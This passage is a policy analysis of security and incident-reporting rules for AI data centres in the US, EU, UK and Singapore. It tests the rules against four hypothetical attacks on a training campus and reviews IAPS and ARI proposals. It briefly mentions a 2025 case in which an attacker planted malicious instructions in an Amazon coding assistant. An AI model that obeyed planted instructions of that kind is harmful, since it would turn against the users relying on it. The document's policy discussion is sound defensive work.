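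All data centres are encouraged to pass the tests, but a "strategic" one must pass them to qualify for extra government help, which could include a faster grid connection. That may be worth more to a developer than a subsidy. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) reports that data centres account for about 73 gigawatts of the demand waiting for a connection, although the regulator considers many of these projects unlikely to be built. Britain's existing data centres have about 2 gigawatts. In October, Microsoft withdrew from a planned £2 billion site in Essex, reportedly after a warning that enough power might not be available until the early to mid-2030s.

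The covenant is policy rather than law, so a company can ignore the security test without breaking any rule. The government has not settled which sites count as strategic, and "above baseline" will be hard to assess until regulations under the cyber bill set a baseline. A grid connection is a strong incentive mainly before a site opens, so an operator may have less reason to keep improving its security afterwards unless the government can withdraw support.

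Singapore has a similar bargaining position because land and electricity are scarce there. Its roughly 70 data centres together have just over 1.6 gigawatts of capacity, not much more than Colossus 2 alone. The government decides who gets new capacity, and awarded 200 megawatts to four operators in August 2026. Under the new law, it can write an operator's promises about investment, jobs and research into its licence and act if the operator breaks them.

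### Singapore's licences

Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the country's data centres will need a licence that carries security duties. Licence holders will have to protect their services against physical and cyber threats, prepare to keep essential operations running, and report certain incidents to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

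The Business Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* adds that operators will have to prepare for fires, floods, power cuts and wrongly configured systems. Singapore had a failure of the last kind in October 2023, when a contractor upgrading the cooling at an Equinix data centre sent a signal to close valves by mistake. The site overheated, and about 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals at two banks failed. A saboteur with the contractor's access could have sent the same signal deliberately. Under a law that covers recovery from both attacks and mistakes, an operator does not have to know which has happened before it responds.

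Parliament also amended the Cybersecurity Act so that most large data centres will have to report cyber incidents in much the same way as owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services such as power and banking. Those owners must report certain incidents within two hours of becoming aware of them. The same deadline for data centres would be far stricter than those in the EU or Britain, but the details are still to come. After two hours, an operator may know little except that something is wrong, so such a report would be more useful for getting help than for explaining the attack.

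Singapore has also moved towards requiring reports of hidden intruders. In July 2025, it disclosed that the spying group UNC3886 was attacking its critical infrastructure, and said that the infrastructure's owners would have to report suspected attacks by advanced groups. The Cyber Security Agency has since updated its code for these owners, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). For espionage, whether data centres get the same duty will matter more than how many hours they have to report.

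Some members of parliament asked whether the new rules would drive investment to neighbouring countries. Senior minister of state Tan Kiat How replied that Singapore was not trying to attract every megawatt it could. Singapore can take that position more easily because it has more applicants than capacity. IMDA will be the main contact where its reporting rules overlap with the Cybersecurity Act, and will pass information to the cyber agency. British operators do not yet have the same assurance, and Microsoft wants the bill to prevent cloud companies from being regulated twice for the same data centres.

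### Fines and late national laws

Suppose a large data centre company has worldwide turnover of $5 billion, of which $500 million comes from Singapore. It could be fined up to $200 million under the British bill and up to $50 million in Singapore. Under NIS2, a member state must set its maximum fine at $100 million or more. A regulator would normally start much lower, but even the smallest of these maximums is several times what a company would pay for an isolated copy of its checkpoints.

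Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and most missed the deadline. In May 2025, the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. The implementing regulation's detailed rules had applied throughout the EU since 2024, but national authorities have to supervise companies and punish breaches. An operator in a late country could therefore be subject to the rules before any authority had full power to enforce them, including through fines.

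A data centre company normally answers to the country where it has its main EU establishment, even for sites elsewhere in the Union. This saves it from dealing with 27 regulators, but oversight of a campus in one country may depend on how quickly another country passed its law and how well it staffed its authority.

Two European Commission proposals to change EU law are pending. The first, from November 2025, would create a single online entry point for incident reports under several laws. The second, from January 2026, would amend NIS2 to simplify the rules on which country supervises a company, ease the burden on some smaller firms and improve the collection of data on ransomware. A single entry point would save a victim from filing several reports during an attack, but it would not bring in-house data centres under NIS2 or settle whether an operator must report the theft of a tenant's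 model.

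## Whether the rules lag, tested on four incidents

The law can leave a data centre exposed in several ways, each needing its own remedy. A rule is missing if no law in force covers the company or the attack. Legislators then have to write one or bring a pending one into force. A rule is untriggered if it covers the company but the incident does not meet its conditions. California's SB 53, for example, is untriggered when a spy copies model weights without injuring anyone, and changing a definition could fix that. A rule is insufficient if the company obeys it and the attacker succeeds anyway. More law may not help then, because someone first has to find a defence that works.

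### One campus, four attacks

Imagine the same campus in the United States, the EU, the UK and Singapore. It has 100,000 B200s and about 200 megawatts of IT power. A publicly traded operator runs it and rents it to a privately owned AI developer, which sells access to its models worldwide. The developer is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply and has signed the EU's code of practice. Neither company has government contracts, and in the EU version the operator has its head office in Germany. The campus suffers four separate attacks, and nobody is hurt in any of them:

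- A spy uses a stolen administrator's login to copy the weights of a model the developer already sells. Nothing stops working.
- Hackers break into a firmware maker and hide a fault in a genuine update. The accelerators make small errors for ten days, which ruins training worth about $228 million.
- Criminals lock the cooling controls and demand $13 million. The accelerators shut down safely and stand idle for two days.
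- A drone destroys one hall and the accelerators in it.

The duty to prevent attacks depends more on the place than on the type of attack.

| Place | Who has to prevent attacks now | What pending rules would add |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer, by following its own published plan for protecting weights | No general duty for operators |
| EU | The operator under NIS2, the developer under the AI Act | No major new measures |
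| UK | The operator, if it counts as a cloud provider | A duty for all data centre operators above the size thresholds |
| Singapore | The operator, only if the government has designated its systems as critical | Security duties in the operator's licence |

Reporting duties vary more. In the next table, "later" refers to the American proposal of 2024, the British bill and ransomware plans, and the Singaporean rules still to come. Deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident or reasonably believes it has occurred, except for the American deadline for reporting a ransom payment, which runs from the payment.

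| Incident | United States | EU | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Now: no report to the government. Later: operator and probably developer to CISA, 72 hours | Operator to the national authority, 24 hours; developer to the EU's AI Office, 5 days | Now: none. Later: operator to Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), 24 hours | Now: none. Later: operator to IMDA, if the rules list such thefts |
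| Corrupted training run | Now: none. Later: as above | As above; firmware maker also reports, 24 hours | Now: none. Later: as above | Now: none. Later: unclear |
| Locked cooling | Now: none. Later: as above, plus any ransom payment, 24 hours | Operator to the national authority, 24 hours | Now: operator to the data protection regulator, 72 hours, if it is a cloud provider. Later: as above, plus a ransomware report, 72 hours | Now: none. Later: operator to IMDA, deadline not set |
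| Destroyed hall | Now: none. Later: possibly CISA, 72 hours | Operator to the national authority, 24 hours | Now: as for locked cooling. Later: operator to Ofcom and the NCSC, 24 hours | Now: none. Later: operator to IMDA, deadline not set |

### Why the copied model is so easy to keep quiet

In the United States, the developer would have promised to protect the weights but would not have to tell the government that it had failed. Losing the model would not have broken SB 53 if the developer had followed its published plan. The operator's duty to inform investors probably wouldn't help, because the model belongs to someone else and the operator may consider its own loss immaterial. The federal reporting law, CIRCIA, would probably close this gap once its final rule takes effect.

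In the EU, the operator would probably have to report the break-in within 24 hours, though perhaps not because of the theft. The weights are the tenant's trade secret, so the operator could argue that none of its own secrets were stolen. But the implementing regulation also covers suspected malicious break-ins that could cause severe disruption. This one would probably qualify, because someone with an administrator's login can often shut servers down as well as copy files. If the spy had used an account that could only read one folder, the operator's duty to report would be much less certain, and the developer's promise under the code might be the only commitment that still applied.

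The two European reports would also go to different offices. The operator might report a break-in without mentioning a model, while the developer might report a stolen model without explaining how the spy got in. Officials would have to combine the two reports to understand the attack.

According to Mondaq, the British bill would add a duty for operators to tell affected customers about an incident "as soon as reasonably practicable". This would be especially useful in a shared facility, where a developer could learn from its landlord that someone had copied its model, even if their contract didn't require a warning.

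### When nobody suspects sabotage

The corrupted training run is the best example of an insufficient rule. The EU's detailed measures require operators to check that security updates come from a trusted source and that nobody has altered them. But the hackers added the fault before the firmware maker signed the update, so an operator that made both checks would still have installed it.

The reporting deadlines also depend on someone recognising an attack. Suppose the developer notices poor results on day 30 of the run, and staff find the altered firmware on day 37. The operator's first report would be due by day 38 in the EU, and by day 40 in the United States under CIRCIA. If staff instead blamed faulty chips and reinstalled an older version of the firmware, the reporting periods would not start.

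The EU's €500,000 financial threshold would not help much, even though the ruined training was worth $228 million. The developer bears that loss and may still have to pay the operator rent, so the operator might have no large direct loss to report. Reporting would then depend on the rule about malicious breaches of data, which again requires a suspicion of malice.

The most useful report could come from the firmware maker. If the maker also sells the product in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to warn European authorities within a day of learning of the malicious code. European officials might hear of an attack on an American campus before American officials did, and could warn other customers.

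### Two attacks that everyone would notice

The operator would almost certainly notice the locked cooling system. In the EU, it has to report a complete outage, however short. In the UK, it currently has no reporting duty as a data centre. The existing rules do cover cloud providers, but Mondaq notes that the definition of a cloud service has caused uncertainty. A company that rents an entire campus to one customer might dispute that it is a cloud provider.

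Britain's planned rules would require more reports. If the operator discovered the attack at noon on Monday, it would have to send Ofcom and the NCSC a first notice by noon on Tuesday and a full one by noon on Thursday. A separate ransomware report would be due by Thursday, and another after 28 days. If the payment ban announced by the Cabinet Office covers data centres, the operator could not pay the ransom, so it would need technicians who can run the pumps by hand.

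The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers the drone attack because it applies to events that interrupt a service, whatever their cause, so an operator would report the resulting fire to a cybersecurity authority. In the United States, the SEC's rule on cyber incidents would not apply, though a listed operator would normally have to disclose a material write-down of the building and its chips.

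None of these reporting duties would have protected the hall. The most direct defence is to shoot the drone down, but a private American operator cannot legally do so and risks prosecution, because federal law treats drones as aircraft. Neighbours, firefighters and journalists would know about the strike within minutes, so the lack of a duty to report it does little harm. It is much more serious when no one has to report that weights were copied, because outsiders may have no other way of finding out.

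The EU looks best in both tables partly because the imaginary operator is based in Germany. France still had no national law implementing NIS2 in mid-November, more than two years after the deadline. Its National Assembly passed a version by 464 votes to 64 on 17 November, but a joint committee of both chambers still had to consider it, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). The French cybersecurity agency would then increase inspections gradually over two years. An operator based in Paris must follow the same European list of measures but is less likely to be inspected.

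### Do companies spend too little on security?

Filling the gaps in the rules makes sense only if companies would not protect these sites well enough by themselves. IAPS argues that they probably won't, because some of the damage from a breach falls on others. A stolen model, for example, may harm national security or help an attacker hack other companies.

These companies already have a great deal to lose. Two idle days on this campus cost about $46 million, and a developer whose best model is stolen may also lose customers. But even large private losses don't always give a company enough reason to buy a safeguard that would be worthwhile for society as a whole. In an invented example, a safeguard costs $30 million a year and reduces the annual chance of theft from 5% to 2%. A theft would cost the developer $600 million and everyone else $1.4 billion.

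The safeguard saves the developer an average of $18 million a year, so the developer would not buy it on cost alone. It saves society $60 million, twice its price. But if the developer's own loss were more than $1 billion, it would buy the safeguard without being required to. Whether companies underinvest therefore depends on how the loss is divided and on the safeguard's price. IAPS reasons from incentives, which is not enough to determine how large the shortfall is.

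The argument is strongest for espionage, where much of the harm may fall on other people. It is weaker for the locked cooling system, since an operator loses money every hour its accelerators are idle, though a contract may leave the tenant with most of the loss. It is weakest for cheap measures, such as isolated copies of checkpoints, which a well-run company should want anyway. Companies that skip these are more likely to be careless than to have calculated that someone else will pay.

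Underinvestment also doesn't prove that a government has to set a legal minimum. The government could pay for research or share intelligence instead, and customers and insurers could demand better protection as a condition of doing business. Justice, in *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, writes that AI should not depend solely on voluntary corporate measures for its protection. That conclusion is reasonable for theft by a foreign state. Customers can't tell when a file has been copied, and insurers try to exclude the most serious attacks by states, so neither puts much pressure on the developer.

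Voluntary arrangements have a better chance of working against other attacks. A bank that rents computing power, for example, will notice an outage and can ask for compensation. Rules that force companies to spend more on security also have limits. IAPS concedes that foreign actors frequently break into high-security government systems, even though the owners have strong reasons to protect them.

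### Can governments write good rules now?

A government that wanted to write a detailed security law for AI data centres today would have little to base it on. NIST's draft has no list of controls that an assessor could check, and the SL5 overlay is an unfinished first version. A law based on either could force operators to buy equipment that turns out to be useless or does not yet exist.

Waiting also has drawbacks. IAPS points out that security is simpler and cheaper to include in a new building than to add later, and that some measures have to be included from the start. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about eleven times today's in two years. Most of the computing in use by then would be in halls designed without a security standard.

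IAPS therefore wants a phased standard that starts with current best practice and rises to protection against capable states. Phasing answers much of the objection. A first version could require isolated backups, separate management networks and two-person approval for deletions. Requirements for shielding or new chips could follow once someone has shown that they work.

Another objection is that companies may learn to pass audits without improving their security. In ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*, the security company NCC Group questions whether the British bill's requirements will "translate into measurable improvements". NCC Group sells security services, but the corrupted training run illustrates its point, since the operator passed every check on the update.

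Regulators could reduce this problem by testing whether safeguards work. An inspector could ask the operator to restore a checkpoint without using its normal administrator accounts, and time the recovery. This would reveal more than reading a written backup policy, but it would require inspectors who understand training clusters. A House of Lords committee urged ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce the rules, according to Martin.

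Rules may also slow construction. The Business Times reports that Thailand froze approvals for new data centres in 2026 while it developed national standards. If a country with unsafe sites stops building for a year, it also goes that year without new, safer ones. Singaporean legislators feared that stricter rules would send investment to neighbouring countries, and the government acknowledged that older data centres may need time to adapt.

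Whether security rules would push operators to move depends on what the rules require. Storing thirty daily copies of a large checkpoint costs about $8,400 a month, which would not persuade anyone to move a campus worth billions. A requirement for guards who can arrive within five minutes and a ban on outside connections might. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that a single federal framework could reduce barriers to construction, because operators face many different state and sector rules. That would work only if the framework replaced some of those rules.

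Driving construction abroad could make security worse. IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permits to push many data centres outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. Governments can attach some duties to the chips or the model instead of the building, as the United States did with its export licences for the Gulf and the EU did with Article 55. These duties still apply when a developer builds abroad, but officials would find it harder to check compliance there.

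### What IAPS would do

The phased standard is one of four recommendations that IAPS makes to Western governments. In the United States, IAPS wants NIST's computer security division to write the standard with the agency's AI centre, the defence and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and industry. Governments could require the standard in purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to show investors and insurers that they are secure. NIST's draft and its July workshop were steps towards such a standard.

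IAPS also wants public money for research into defences that companies neglect, including protection against side-channel attacks and theft of model weights. It suggests two new programme managers at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain. Prizes and grants to small firms could support the same work. Research is the right response to insufficient rules, such as those that failed to stop the tampered firmware, but it would not help an operator whose cooling controls are exposed this winter.

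The third recommendation is for AI companies and governments to share information about incidents and near misses. IAPS wants CIRCIA to cover the relevant data centres. If CIRCIA does not cover them, IAPS would accept a voluntary arrangement. It would also use federal purchasing to require reports. In return, officials would share declassified intelligence with companies. Sharing information would help most with the copied weights and the corrupted training run, where one victim may see too little to recognise the attacker.

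Companies have objected to similar duties in CISA's proposal. According to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), they fear that the agency would collect sensitive information from victims and too many minor reports. The first concern is reasonable, because a collection of reports on weaknesses in AI data centres would be worth stealing. CISA could ask for less detail at first and store the most sensitive parts separately.

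Reporting near misses would add to the volume, but the British government said in October that it would look at how to identify and report them, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Standard questions would make large numbers of reports easier to use. In November, CISA added a common vocabulary for attackers' techniques to its voluntary reporting form so that it can spot connections between incidents, MeriTalk reports.

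The fourth recommendation is to move production of important components out of China. The Commerce Department would map where the parts come from, then discourage the use of Chinese ones through import rules and conditions on export licences. These measures would not have saved the training run if the hacked firmware maker was American.

### A critical infrastructure sector for AI

In *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks the president to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, covering models, data centres, chip production and the platforms that deliver AI to users. As with the existing sectors, designation alone would not oblige operators to do anything. ARI therefore also asks Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security requirements, which could fill the largest American gap in the prevention table.

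ARI uses a test that CISA has proposed for new sectors. A sector must provide a common function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and it must benefit from government coordination. The four incidents support the claim that AI meets the third condition. Space companies have also sought a designation without getting one, but federal rules already cover much of what they do, so AI has a stronger case on that condition.

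It is less clear that losing AI would be debilitating. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week. Frequent use is weak evidence of dependence, because many of those employees could still do their work without AI, but more slowly. A better argument is that many organisations rely on the same few products. In July 2025, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, but a mistake in the instructions kept them from running. The attack did not require access to a data centre, so it supports protecting AI as a whole more than special rules for buildings.

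ARI wants CISA to lead the new sector. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote its report, told Johnson that CISA already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that span industries. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, expects any attempt to name a lead agency to start a fight between agencies over the role. The Commerce and Treasury departments have been prominent in the Trump administration's work on AI and may not want to give way.

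Hayden expects critical infrastructure rules to cover at least frontier models one day, either in a new sector or in existing ones such as IT. Using an existing sector looks like the better first step for data centres, since most already fit into IT, which CISA leads. CISA could create a group for AI data centres there without waiting for the president to settle which department is in charge. Congress would still have to act for the group to have binding security requirements.

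The American Security Project complains that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to attacks on data centres. A lead agency would help in all four incidents, because the operator would know whom to call. But an agency can offer that help under the current sectors. It is harder to decide who should have the power to order an operator to improve its defences, and a dispute between agencies over that power could delay even the measures everyone agrees on.

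### Microsoft and the cost of reporting twice

If criminals locked the same cooling controller at campuses in all four places, the operator could have to report to several governments on different forms while its staff were still trying to restart the pumps. Reporting duties can also overlap within a country. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) reports that CIRCIA's proposed scope includes 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that already report to the Defense Department, nearly a quarter of the 316,000 organisations expected to come under the rule.

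Overlap between reporting rules is a reason to combine reports, and some governments are trying to. CIRCIA allows an exception for a company that reports to another federal agency if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA, according to National Law Review. The French bill would create a single desk for reports to the cybersecurity agency, the data protection authority and two financial regulators, ChannelNews reports. Neither arrangement requires the government to go without information about an attack.

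The British bill would regulate both cloud services and data centres, so a cloud company that runs its own buildings could have two sets of duties for the same operations. According to Mondaq, Microsoft has asked for the bill's new data centre category to explicitly exclude sites that serve as infrastructure for other regulated digital services.

The complaint is fair where the duties are the same. If the cooling fails at a site that supports only Microsoft's cloud, two investigations into the same pumps would duplicate work. But an exclusion could open a new gap if the cloud rules covered power, cooling or physical access less fully. It would also be hard to apply to a building where a company rents out some accelerators and trains its own models on the rest. Having one lead regulator and a single report that satisfies both sets of rules would remove most of the duplicated work and keep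 the whole building covered.
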